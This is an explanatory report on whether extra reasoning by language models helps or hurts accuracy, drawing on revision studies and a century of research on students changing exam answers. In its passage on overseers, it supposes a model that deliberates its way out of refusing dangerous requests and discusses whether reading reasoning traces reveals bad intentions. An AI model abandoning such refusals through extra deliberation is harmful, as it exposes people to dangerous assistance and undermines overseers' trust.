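# When further deliberation should overturn a reasoning model's initial answer

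## First answers, final answers and the arithmetic of revision

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made these models widely known in 2024 and 2025, largely because their accuracy on difficult mathematics, science and programming questions rose when they wrote more before answering. Writing more also gives a model more opportunities to change its answer, not always for the better. Education researchers have long studied how test-takers change their answers, and have found that they correct an error more often than they introduce one. It is less settled whether reasoning models do the same, and under what conditions.

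*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The model had to give a count from a picture of bricks. Partway through its reasoning it had the right count, 6, but it then wrote incorrectly that two bricks were missing on the right side and finished with 5. The arithmetic after this false observation was consistent, so checking it would not have exposed the mistake.

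Revision can also correct wrong answers, and in some settings it corrects more answers than it spoils. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, answer 1,319 school arithmetic problems and then review each answer with no new information. The second pass corrected 130 wrong answers and made 44 right answers wrong.

Developers usually build reasoning models in two stages, according to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. They first fine-tune a language model on worked examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. The model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before its final answer. Traces tend to start by defining the problem and breaking it into parts, then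 go through rounds of reworking before the model settles on an answer. In one 97-step trace in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), the model computed a number digit by digit and went back to adjust the previous digits each time an earlier borrowing mistake produced an impossible value.

Reasoning effort is a setting or token budget that controls how much a model thinks before answering (a token is a word or a piece of one). A tight budget can cut a reasoning trace off partway instead of making it more concise. Zhang allowed another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 1,024 tokens of reasoning per arithmetic problem, and 650 of its 1,319 first traces hit that limit, so many of the "first answers" in that test came from interrupted reasoning.

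### What counts as the initial answer

The initial answer is the answer held before further deliberation. In an exam it is easy to identify, because it is the option a person marks first. A reasoning model leaves no such mark, so researchers have used three substitutes.

The no-thinking answer is the one the model gives with reasoning switched off. Comparing it with the final answer measures the effect of the whole trace.

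A candidate answer is an answer the model itself states in its trace before it finishes thinking, and many studies treat the first of these as the initial answer. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models and had another language model mark every line that stated an answer to the problem. Human checkers accepted about 94% of the marks in a sample of 426. But the first candidate can come late. On AIME2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,300 tokens before its first candidate and 3,700 after it. Comparing the first candidate with the final answer leaves out everything in the first three-quarters of that trace.

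A forced answer is the one a model gives when a researcher cuts its trace short and makes it answer at that point. Caldarella and colleagues cut each trace at every line break and prompted an answer by appending a sentence that began "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did much the same after every sentence. Their first cut comes before any reasoning, so the answer there is in effect the no-thinking answer.

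Further thinking on the same thirty AIME2025 problems can look like a large gain, a slight gain or a large loss, depending on which of these comparisons is used. Caldarella and colleagues found that Qwen3 scored 25.0% with no reasoning and 58.3% with its full trace, a gain of 33 points. Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 67.9% on its first candidate answers and 70.8% on its final ones, a gain of 3 points. Caldarella and colleagues also calculated that Qwen3 would have scored 91.7% had it stopped at the first cut that yielded the correct answer. Compared with that score, the full trace shows a loss of 33 points. The two teams used different settings, so their scores are not directly comparable. The 91.7% figure also depends on an answer key to choose the stopping point, and a trace with several hundred cuts gives the model several hundred chances to be right once.

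The counts differ for several reasons, one of which is that forced answers can change briefly and then revert. Datta and colleagues found about three such flips per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions, each lasting up to three sentences. They regard most of these as local instability and suggest counting a change only after the new answer has held for several steps. Counting every flip gives far more changes of answer than a reader of the trace would notice.

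Forcing an answer can also reveal what the model will say well before it states anything. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with the judgement of a separate model that read the same partial trace and reported which answer, if any, the first model had reached. On questions that mostly test recall, forcing revealed the eventual answer much earlier than reading did. The gap was smaller on graduate-level science questions. A forced-answer count will include changes of answer that happen before the model first writes one down, which a candidate count will miss.

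*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) treats the answer that follows from the first reasoning step alone as the initial answer. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) cut the trace at several points and let the model generate new reasoning from each one. This measures where the reasoning was heading more than what the model would have answered at that point.

The final answer also needs care, because it comes after the trace and may not match it. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a model that misread a problem, corrected itself and ended its trace with the right result, but then gave a wrong final answer. Conversely, in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models gave right final answers after traces that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

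### Four outcomes and a break-even point

Once a study has defined its initial and final answers, every question falls into one of four groups. Zhang's counts for the 1,319 arithmetic problems are as follows.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 1,005 | 44 |
| Wrong at first | 130 | 140 |

A wrong-to-right change replaces an incorrect answer with the correct one, and a right-to-wrong change does the reverse. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right, here 130 of 270, or 48.1%. The damage rate is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong, here 44 of 1,049, or 4.2%. The net gain is the number of wrong-to-right changes minus the number of right-to-wrong changes, divided by the total number of questions, here 6.5%.

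The wrong-wrong group includes cases where the model keeps the same wrong answer and cases where it swaps one wrong answer for another, which Kang and colleagues count separately. A swap between wrong answers leaves accuracy unchanged but affects the share of changes that help. Such swaps cannot happen on a yes-or-no question, where a model that abandons a wrong answer is bound to be right. With four options, as *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) points out, a model that knows its first answer is wrong and guesses among the other three will correct 33.3% of its errors. In that study, GPT-4o corrected 33.4% of its wrong answers when told which ones they were. A correction rate that sounds respectable may therefore come from guessing, with no insight into the problem.

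Comparing only the first and final answers also hides what happened between them. Harmful overthinking means reaching a correct answer during reasoning and then finishing with a wrong one, whatever the model would have answered at first. A model that starts wrong, becomes right and ends wrong fits this definition, but the table would count it as a wrong-wrong case. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows that when scoring software marks an answer wrong because it cannot read it, a difference in formatting alone can be mistaken for a repair or a regression.

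The rates combine in a simple way. Write *a* for initial accuracy, *c* for the correction rate and *d* for the damage rate. Of the initially right answers, a share 1 − *d* survives. Of the initially wrong answers, which make up 1 − *a* of the total, a share *c* becomes right. Adding the two groups gives

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*.

The net gain is therefore (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*. Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ad*, which is the same as requiring that

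*c*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of initially right answers for each initially wrong one. If a model starts with nine right answers for every wrong one, revision can spoil nine times as many answers as it can fix, so it raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than nine times the damage rate.

Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, so that *c*/*d* is 6. Whether revision raises or lowers its accuracy then depends entirely on its initial accuracy.

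| Initial accuracy | Points gained by correction | Points lost to damage | Final accuracy | *c*/*d* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 | 2.5 | 62.5% | 1 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 82.0% | 4 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 | 88.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 4.75 | 91.75% | 19 |

The same reviser raises accuracy on hard sets of questions, where initial accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *d*), and lowers it on easier sets, where initial accuracy is above that threshold. In this example the threshold is 85.7%.

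Two of Zhang's measurements come close to this textbook case. Neither involves a reasoning model, but the same arithmetic applies. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short passages, corrected 35.0% of its errors and spoiled 5.4% of its right answers. Its initial accuracy was about 89%, so to break even it had to correct errors at 8.4 times the rate at which it spoiled right answers. It managed 6.4 times and lost 1.1 points. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on the arithmetic problems, also corrected 35.0% of its errors but spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, more than three times the larger model's rate. It still gained 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its initial answers were right, so net gain alone would make it look like much the better reviser.

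Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the formula is an exact identity for any set of questions with both answers recorded. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had earlier made the same split between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. The two rates cannot be recovered from published accuracies, however. Reitich gives the example of GPT-4, which in a 2024 study fell from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. It could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and lost eight right ones, or fixed all nine and lost seventeen.

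The rates also depend on more than the model itself. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, for each of 500 arithmetic problems, and Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Rates also vary with the difficulty of the questions. When the mix of questions changed in Reitich's tests, forecasts that used separate rates for each level of difficulty had about half the average error of forecasts that used a single pair of rates. This limits the worked example above, which holds *c* and *d* fixed while *a* changes. Wrong answers to harder questions may well be harder to correct, in which case revision would help less on hard sets than the table suggests.

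The formula extends to repeated revision. If both rates stay constant from round to round, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes, accuracy moves toward *c*/(*c* + *d*) regardless of where it started. In the example, accuracy approaches 85.7% whether the model starts at 50% or 90%. The assumption may not hold widely, since in the experiments of *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, which ran to five passes, revisions after the first added almost no new information.

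### The policy question and the single case

Answer review means looking again at an answer, whether or not it then changes. It raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is a policy question about whether the model should deliberate further on a given kind of problem. The second arises in a single case, when an earlier answer and a later one disagree and somebody has to decide which is more likely to be right.

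If only the average rates are known, both questions depend on the same inequality. In the worked example at 50% initial accuracy, corrections outnumber losses by six to one, so a later answer that differs is more likely to be correct than the earlier one. (This sets aside swaps between two wrong answers, where the choice makes no difference.) At 90%, losses outnumber corrections by three to two, so the earlier answer is more likely to be correct. Llama-3.1-70B's yes-or-no answers fit the second pattern. Its revisions changed the correctness of 281 answers, and the later answer was correct in 122 of them, or 43%.

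The questions can have different answers once the particular case offers more evidence, such as a calculation that somebody can check. Always revising at 90% initial accuracy gives 88.5%, but a perfect judge who saw both answers and picked a correct one whenever there was one would reach 93%. So always taking the revision can be a bad policy even though some revisions are worth accepting. Zhang draws a related practical distinction between a gate and an acceptance rule. A gate uses only the initial answer to decide whether to run a review, so it can save the extra reasoning. An acceptance rule always runs the review and then chooses between the answers.

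Another option besides the first and last answers is the one the model reaches most often when restarted from points along its own trace. Hammoud and colleagues show a competition problem on which the model finished with 50, but its most common answer after these restarts was 96, which was correct.

These distinctions matter to overseers, the people, institutions or automated judges that decide how far to rely on a model's answer. Two claims could lead an overseer to prefer long deliberation. The first is that more reasoning makes an answer more trustworthy, meaning more likely to be right and so deserving of more reliance. Caldarella and colleagues identify a version of this claim as the premise behind giving models more computation at the time of use. But an overseer judging one long trace faces the single-case question, and average gains from longer thinking are mainly evidence about the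 policy question.

The other claim, that longer deliberation is safer, has two parts. The first is that a model that reasons for longer will behave less harmfully. The second is the hope, as Boppana and colleagues describe it, that people who can read the reasoning will be able to spot bad intentions or flawed logic in it. Evidence about correct answers does not settle either part. Reitich's arithmetic does apply to the model's behaviour, because it requires only a yes-or-no standard applied before and after deliberation, and that standard can be "safe" instead of "correct". A model that would refuse 95% of dangerous requests without further deliberation would become less safe overall if deliberating more led it to abandon more than one in nineteen of those refusals, even if it also corrected every initial failure.

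## What exam records show about changed answers

The first and last answers a person marks for an exam question are enough to place it in one of the four outcome groups. Education researchers have counted changed answers this way since at least 1928, when Lehman published an article on whether test-takers benefit from changing their initial decisions in a true-false test. *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review* (Procop, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) traces the warning against changing answers back to at least 1929.

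For most of that time, researchers looked for erasures and crossed-out marks on paper exams, or asked students to write down each change as they made it. Both methods miss some changes. In *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, Bauer, Kopp and Fischer (2007) had 79 medical students in Munich record their changes by hand, but had to discard 39 changed answers, about a tenth of the total, because the marks were unclear.

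A computer can log every selection and its timing, but researchers must decide what counts as a change. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019) counted a change only if the examinee had moved on to another question and come back, which excludes slips fixed at once. In *Beyond the Bubble* (Hardy, Kostal and colleagues, 2026), students changed 5.5% of their answers in an experiment where they could make changes on a separate second pass, and 17.5% in another where software logged every click. Forced answers and candidate answers give different counts of a reasoning model's changes for much the same reason.

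### Which way the changes go

Benjamin, Cavell and Shallenberger reviewed 33 studies of answer changing in 1984, and none found that changing answers made test-takers do worse, according to Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues. Test-takers in those studies changed between 2% and 9% of their answers. A 1994 meta-analysis, cited by Procop and colleagues, found that 57% of changes were wrong-to-right and 21% were right-to-wrong. A 2011 study concluded that changing answers does harm, but the researchers retracted that result because of an error in their analysis.

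*Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, 2005) examines why people believe they should stick with their first answer. Coders first checked the midterm exams of 1,561 introductory psychology students at the University of Illinois and found 3,291 answer changes, about two per student. Of these, 51% were from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another.

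Later counts point the same way, though the ratio of good changes to bad ones varies a good deal.

| Study | Answers changed | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong | Wrong-to-wrong | Ratio of wrong-to-right to right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirtz and colleagues, psychology midterms | not given | 51% | 25% | 23% | 2.0 |
| Bauer and colleagues, medical course exam | 5.2% | 48% | 22% | 30% | 2.2 |
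| Ouyang and colleagues, medical licensing exam | 3.2% | 42% | 29% | 27% | 1.5 |
| Hardy and colleagues, second pass | 5.5% | 50% | 17% | 33% | 2.9 |
| Hardy and colleagues, every click | 17.5% | 56% | 23% | 21% | 2.4 |

The second-pass ratio of 2.9 comes from only 46 changes, 23 good and eight bad, so a few different decisions would have changed it substantially. The licensing exam has by far the largest sample and the lowest ratio. The stricter counting rule may explain part of the gap, since slips that people fix immediately are usually wrong-to-right changes. Licensing candidates also prepare for months, so they may have fewer careless errors to find.

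Students who change an answer are doing more than guessing. Most questions in the Munich exam had five options, so a student who abandoned a wrong answer and picked at random among the other four would have been right a quarter of the time. About 61% of changes from a wrong answer ended on the right one, and the figure for the licensing exam is almost the same. Bauer and colleagues attribute the difference to partial knowledge, since a student who cannot produce the answer can often still recognise that one option fits better than another. These figures cover only the answers students chose to change, which may differ from the ones they left alone.

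Later changes to an answer were much less useful than the first. In Munich, students changed their answer two or more times on 27 questions. Most of these further changes went from one wrong answer to another, and together they added about a tenth of a point per student who made them. Ouyang and colleagues cite a smaller German study of 36 candidates in a national medical exam, in which scores similarly rose after the first change to an answer but not after later ones.

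### The medical licensing exam

Physicians with an MD must pass a three-step examination to get a US licence. Ouyang and colleagues studied the second step, a computer-based test of clinical knowledge, using the records of 27,830 people who took it between August 2015 and August 2016. The test had eight one-hour blocks of 40 to 45 questions each. Examinees could return to any question in a block until they finished that block. The researchers analysed the fourth block, then repeated the analysis on the eighth in case fatigue altered behaviour by the end of the day.

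In the fourth block, 99% of examinees went back to at least one question, and 68% changed at least one answer. The average examinee revisited 16 questions, kept the same answer on 14.6 and changed 1.4. Of those changes, 0.59 were wrong-to-right, 0.40 right-to-wrong and 0.38 wrong-to-wrong. In the remaining 0.03, the examinee left a right answer and later came back to it. The eighth block gave nearly identical results. Its ratio of wrong-to-right to right-to-wrong changes was 1.50, compared with 1.48 in the fourth.

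So examinees often reviewed their answers, but they made a change in only about one of every eleven revisits. Good changes outnumbered bad ones by an average of 0.19 questions per block, a net gain of only about 0.4%. If the other blocks resembled these two, the average examinee gained about one and a half questions over the whole day. That could decide the result for someone at the pass mark but would hardly matter to most others.

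Stronger examinees changed answers more successfully. Ouyang and colleagues sorted people by total score into three groups: low (failed), medium (passed by up to one standard deviation), and high (passed by more than that).

| Group | Questions revisited | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong | Wrong-to-wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.9 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Medium | 14.6 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.44 |
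| Low | 12.1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.28 |

All three groups changed about 1.4 answers per block. The low group more often changed one wrong answer to another. It also revisited fewer questions, perhaps because its members needed more of the hour to finish.

If everyone had the same correction rate and the same damage rate, the break-even arithmetic would give the reverse of this pattern. The high group spoiled no more answers than the low group, although they had more right answers at risk, and they fixed more, although they had fewer wrong ones. Their correction rate must therefore have been higher and their damage rate lower. The knowledge that helps someone answer correctly at first seems also to help them tell which answers need changing.

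Results from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for postgraduate study, are similar. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test, redesigned it in 2011 so that people could skip questions and change answers. Liu and colleagues at ETS then analysed more than 17,000 test sections taken by students in 12 countries. The better students did overall, the more they gained from being able to rethink their answers, according to Sparks (2015) in *Assessment Report Roundup*. Evidence on how often stronger students change answers is less consistent. Procop and colleagues describe a 2024 study of a first-year anatomy course in which the best students made the fewest changes, while the weakest made the most and often changed the same answer several times before settling on a wrong one.

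### How many people lose points

Many examinees can lose points by changing answers even when the average score rises. Among licensing examinees who changed at least one answer in the fourth block, 44.7% raised their score for the block, 27.8% lowered it and 27.5% left it unchanged. Among all examinees, including those who changed nothing, 18.9% lost points.

Luck could explain why some examinees gained points by changing answers and others lost them, without any difference in skill. A randomly chosen change in the block raised the score 42% of the time and lowered it 29% of the time, close to the split among examinees. Those who lost points had changed 2.0 answers on average, and those who gained had changed 2.2. With so few changes each, many people would end up worse off even if everyone had the same favourable odds. Over the full exam of eight blocks, an examinee could expect to make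 about 11 changes. If these were independent and had the same odds, the chance of finishing with a lower score would still be a little under one in four.

The equivalent figures for the Graduate Record Examination look much better, but they cover more than changes to existing answers. Sparks reports that 83% of test-takers who changed answers on the quantitative questions improved their score, as did 68% on the verbal ones. ETS's *Your First Instinct May Not Always Be Correct on Multiple-choice Questions* (2013) reports an earlier ETS analysis of more than 8,000 test-takers, which found shares of 71.7% for quantitative questions and 77.1% for verbal ones. That analysis counted filling in a blank as a change. A blank scores nothing, so filling it in cannot lower the score, and ETS's *Your First Instinct May Not Always Be Correct on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2015) confirms that everybody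 who returned to a skipped question got the same score or a better one. The percentages therefore overstate what people gained by reconsidering an answer they had already given.

ETS also had a product to promote, and in both statements it advertised the freedom to change answers as a feature that rival admissions tests lacked. *Going With First Instinct Not Always Best Test Strategy, Research Finds* (Adams, 2013) reports that overall scores did not rise significantly in the first year of the new design. A benefit as small as the one in the licensing exam would be hard to detect in such a comparison.

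The first experiment by Hardy and colleagues helps show why the gains are small, because every student had to review every answer. The 105 undergraduates read a geology chapter, answered eight questions, and after a short break saw the same questions again with their own answers displayed. The published accuracies imply that 562 of the 840 initial answers were right and 278 were wrong. Students corrected only 23 of the wrong answers, a correction rate of 8.3%, and changed eight of the right ones to wrong ones, a damage rate of 1.4%. The net gain was 15 answers, or 1.8% of the total.

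Zhang's small reasoning model, by contrast, corrected nearly half of its errors on arithmetic problems. The tasks are too different to compare the results directly, but they suggest that the students and the model revise differently. These students hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one, and they left nearly all their wrong answers unchanged.

### Time and explanation

Examinees in the licensing exam spent slightly less time on good changes than on bad ones, the opposite of what we would expect if longer thought led to better changes. After adjusting for the examinee's ability and the question's difficulty, Ouyang and colleagues estimated that people spent 44.0 seconds reconsidering an answer they changed from wrong to right, 46.4 seconds on one they changed from right to wrong, and 50.4 seconds on one they changed from one wrong answer to another. The 2.4-second gap between good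 and bad changes is statistically reliable in a sample this large but far too small to help anyone judge a particular change.

The 2024 anatomy study found a much wider gap. Single wrong-to-right changes took 45 seconds on average, while single right-to-wrong changes took just over two minutes. Procop and colleagues take this as a sign that good changes usually come quickly and that a long struggle is a warning. Question difficulty could also explain the gap, because hard questions take longer and a second choice on them is more likely to be wrong. The much smaller gap in the licensing exam, where the analysis allowed for difficulty, fits that explanation, though the two exams differ in other ways. Longer reconsideration was not associated with better changes in either exam.

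Hardy and colleagues tested a more demanding kind of deliberation by making some students write out their reasons. In the first experiment, all students rated their confidence in each answer on the second pass, but half had to explain the answer first. Those who wrote explanations averaged 37 seconds per question, while the others averaged six. They scored 69.3%, compared with 68.2% for the others, a difference well within chance, and they were no more likely to revise their answers. A second experiment with 298 students and 16 questions had the same outcome. Explaining took about three times as long, and accuracy was 66.7% with explanations and 65.2% without.

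Explaining may still be useful. In two earlier experiments on similar geology material, students who explained their answers did better on an immediate test. Students in both of Hardy's groups also rated their confidence, which may have been enough to make everyone pause and reconsider. But the result does show that the effort of writing a justification does not necessarily improve the answer.

The content of students' explanations was more informative than whether they wrote one. Hardy and colleagues sorted the explanations by type and compared them with admitted guesses. The odds of a correct answer were 2.8 times as high when the explanation drew on a relevant concept from the chapter, and 1.5 times as high when it was based on familiarity ("It sounded right"). Confidence differed much less between these two types. On a five-point scale, students were 1.5 points more confident than guessers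 when they cited a concept and 1.2 points more confident when the answer merely sounded right. These are correlations, and students who understood the chapter were probably better at both answering and explaining.

People changed few answers, and they were more likely to change the ones they were less confident in. In the first experiment, where students rated their confidence in each answer before they could revise it, the odds of a change were about 45% lower for each extra point of confidence.

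### Why most people believe the opposite

Wirtz and colleagues report that roughly three in four students think changing answers lowers their score. In a survey at Texas A&M University, 55% of faculty said that changing an answer was likely to lower a score, and 16% said that it would raise it. When ETS asked nearly 2,000 test-takers whether an original or a changed answer was more likely to be correct, 59% chose the original and 14% the changed one.

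Kruger and his colleagues attribute the belief that changing answers is a bad idea to regret. Changing a right answer to a wrong one loses as many marks as considering the right answer but sticking with a wrong one. But the person who changed caused the loss by acting, and can easily imagine having kept the right answer. If that mistake hurts more, people will remember it better, and their memories will then seem to support the belief.

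Three experiments tested the steps of this account. In one, undergraduates imagined making each mistake in an important exam. By a wide margin, they judged changing a right answer to be more regrettable, foolish and avoidable than keeping a wrong one. This shows the difference in regret, but only for an imagined exam.

In the next experiment, which dealt with memory, participants spent 30 minutes on difficult questions from college and graduate admissions tests. When they were unsure, they could select two answers and then say which had been their first instinct. Those who stuck with their first instinct were wrong more often than those who switched, but participants later remembered the reverse. Participants identified their first instinct after considering both options, so they may not always have identified it accurately.

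In the last experiment, participants watched a mock quiz show, modelled on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, in which the contestant either always stuck with a first instinct or always switched. The researchers arranged the answers so that both strategies produced the same number of right and wrong answers. Viewers still found the switching contestant's mistakes more frustrating, remembered switching as having done more harm, and rated it as the worse strategy. The more frustrated they were, the more harm they remembered.

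Regret may not be the only reason people distrust changing answers. *Myth*, Bernstein's lesson plan for psychology teachers, says that students also tend to overestimate how many of their answers are correct, which would make any change look risky. The belief is partly true, because on most exams first answers are right more often than not, but people wrongly apply it to the particular answers they have come to doubt. More than a quarter of the licensing examinees who changed an answer also lost points in that block, so many people who distrust revision can cite a time it hurt their own score.

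Teachers also pass on the advice. In early 2025 the American Board of Pathology surveyed the directors of US pathology residency programmes. Of the 87 who replied, 80 had heard the warning against changing answers, and 58 had heard it from a mentor. When asked whether it was true, 22 said yes, 23 said no and 42 did not know. Fifteen had given the advice to their own trainees, most often because they thought instinct was the best guide when certainty is low. The exam records are evidence against this, because people tend to change answers they are unsure of, and those changes help more often than they hurt.

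Before their exam, Bauer and colleagues told a randomly chosen 41 of the 79 Munich students that changing an answer once, when in doubt, is statistically beneficial. Two earlier studies of this kind had found no relevant effect on behaviour, while one had found both more changes and higher scores. The informed students changed 4.8 answers on average and the others 3.3, a statistically significant difference. The informed group gained 1.8 points from their changes and the others 0.9, but that difference narrowly missed significance, and total scores hardly differed. The sample was small, but the extra changes seemed no worse than the ones students made without encouragement.

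## Causal analyses and experiments on human second thoughts

Students gain a little from the answers they change in exams, but they might not gain more by changing more of them. They mostly change answers they have come to doubt, perhaps after noticing a misread word or remembering a fact. The favourable ratios in exam records come from this small, self-chosen set, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if students also changed answers that still looked right to them.

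### A finding of harm and its correction

The best-known claim that changing answers does harm came from van der Linden, Jeon and Ferrara (2011), in *A Paradox in the Study of the Benefits of Test Item Review*. They argued that earlier researchers had ignored differences in ability, which could affect both how students change their answers and how well they score. They analysed 2,555 third-graders' answers to a 65-question mathematics test using item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. They estimated substantial losses from changing answers at every level of ability. They suggested that some computerised tests might not need to let people go back, since "little may be gained and much risked".

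The raw counts from the same test suggested the opposite. Students changed 11,543 wrong answers to right ones and 1,454 right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of almost eight to one. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) explained the conflict as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population reverses within its subgroups. Their main illustration is a simplified version of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84% of men and 78% of women got in, yet each of two faculties accepted a larger share of women than of men. The overall figure favoured men because more women applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants. Similarly, changing answers might look helpful across all students while hurting students at each level of ability.

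That explanation cannot apply to the marks students actually won and lost by changing answers, because those marks add up across ability levels. If students at every ability level had spoiled more answers than they fixed, spoiled answers would also outnumber fixed ones in total. Instead, students fixed about 10,000 more answers than they spoiled. The losses in the model must have concerned some other quantity or come from a mistake.

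Van der Linden and his co-authors published an erratum acknowledging that they had misaligned their data files. When they ran the model on the corrected files, it failed to converge, meaning the calculation never settled on stable estimates, so they no longer had a result in either direction. Bridgeman (2012), in *A Simple Answer to a Simple Question on Changing Answers*, reported a reanalysis of the same data. According to Kim (2019), in *Apples to Oranges*, Bridgeman found that changing answers helped. Kievit and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2013 without mentioning the erratum.

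### Changed answers and kept answers

Kim argued that the two sides had been asking about different groups of answers. His analysis uses the potential outcomes framework, a standard tool for studying cause and effect. For each student and question, the effect of changing the first answer is the mark the student would get by changing it minus the mark they would get by keeping it. Researchers can normally observe only one of these marks, since a student either keeps an answer or changes it.

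On a true/false question, however, they can work out the other one, because changing the answer always reverses the mark. Each of the four outcome groups then has a known effect, as this example with 100 answers shows.

| First and final answer | Changed? | Mark if kept | Mark if changed | Effect of changing | Answers in example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right (RR) | No | 1 | 0 | −1 | 70 |
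| Wrong, wrong (WW) | No | 0 | 1 | +1 | 18 |
| Wrong, right (WR) | Yes | 0 | 1 | +1 | 8 |
| Right, wrong (RW) | Yes | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The average effect for the answers students changed, which statisticians call the effect on the treated, is

(WR − RW)/(WR + RW) = (8 − 4)/(8 + 4) = +0.33.

Each change was worth a third of a mark on average. For the answers students kept, the average effect of changing them would have been

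(WW − RR)/(WW + RR) = (18 − 70)/(18 + 70) = −0.59.

So the students gained from the 12 changes they made, but would have lost heavily by changing the other 88 answers. Changing all 100 would have left them with 26 right answers instead of 74, an average effect of −0.48 per answer. This average depends only on how many first answers were right, not on which 12 the students chose to change, so it doesn't measure how good they are at revising.

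Exam questions usually have more than two options, so the effect on kept answers can only be bounded. A student who kept a wrong answer might have switched to the right option or to another wrong one, and nobody can know which. The effect on changed answers can still be calculated exactly, by keeping the same numerator and adding changes from one wrong answer to another to the denominator.

Kim applied this to a statewide mathematics test that 69,806 fifth-graders took. On the first question, students made 740 wrong-to-right changes, 111 right-to-wrong changes and 120 changes between wrong answers, so they gained an average of (740 − 111)/971, or 0.65 of a mark, per change. Changing the answers they kept would have lost them an average of between 0.75 and 0.87 of a mark per answer. Averaged over all 53 questions, students gained 0.40 of a mark from their changes and would have lost between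 0.20 and 0.60 by changing the answers they kept. On three questions, their changes did not help on average.

He then analyzed the disputed third-grade data, after confirming with van der Linden's team that the data error had not affected their published table of counts. The table did not record changes from one wrong answer to another, so he simulated many ways of filling in the missing detail. In every simulation, the average effect was positive for changed answers (0.15 to 0.78) and negative for kept ones (−1.00 to −0.26). By the same formula, the changes in the medical licensing exam were worth only about 0.14 of a mark each.

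Kim thinks this settles the debate, and it does explain how the traditional ratio can be correct without supporting a general rule to change answers. But his figure for kept answers describes what would happen if students changed all of them, which nobody recommends. A teacher who encourages students to change more answers has in mind the few kept answers they doubted most, and more of those may be wrong than right. The Munich experiment is better evidence on this point because it prompted students to make extra changes, and these seemed no worse than their unprompted changes.

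Kim advises examinees to do whatever they believe is right. But Procop and colleagues point out that students who have learned to distrust changing answers may keep an answer even when they have come to think another is correct.

### Changing an answer and reviewing it

Test designers can decide whether students may review their answers, but they cannot sensibly order a student to change one. Van der Linden's team and their critics both used evidence about changing answers to argue about whether to allow review. Kim objects that the effect of allowing review cannot be inferred from the effect of changing answers. Most reviews end with the same answer, and the chance to review might affect different students differently. Even if allowing review leads students to change more answers, and changes help on average, scores could still fall if the extra changes came mainly from students whose changes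 tend to lower their scores.

In a second paper, *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams* (2019), Kim tried to estimate the effect of reviewing from ordinary answer sheets, which don't show whether a student reconsidered an unchanged answer. This matters little for the answers students did review, because a review that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't affect the mark. Reviewing those answers therefore helped on average whenever wrong-to-right changes outnumbered right-to-wrong ones. This was true of 52 of the 53 questions on a mathematics test that 71,902 fourth-graders took. On the remaining question, 595 students changed a wrong answer to the right one and 1,238 did the reverse. Kim did not have the wording of that question and could not explain the exception.

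The answer sheets don't show how many unreviewed answers a second look would have changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong. Allowing for every possibility, Kim found that the effect of reviewing on the whole class could have been positive or negative on each of the 53 questions. To conclude that reviewing generally helps, he had to assume that it would have fixed more of the unreviewed answers than it would have spoiled. He considers this plausible when students are doing their best, but acknowledges that he cannot test it with the data.

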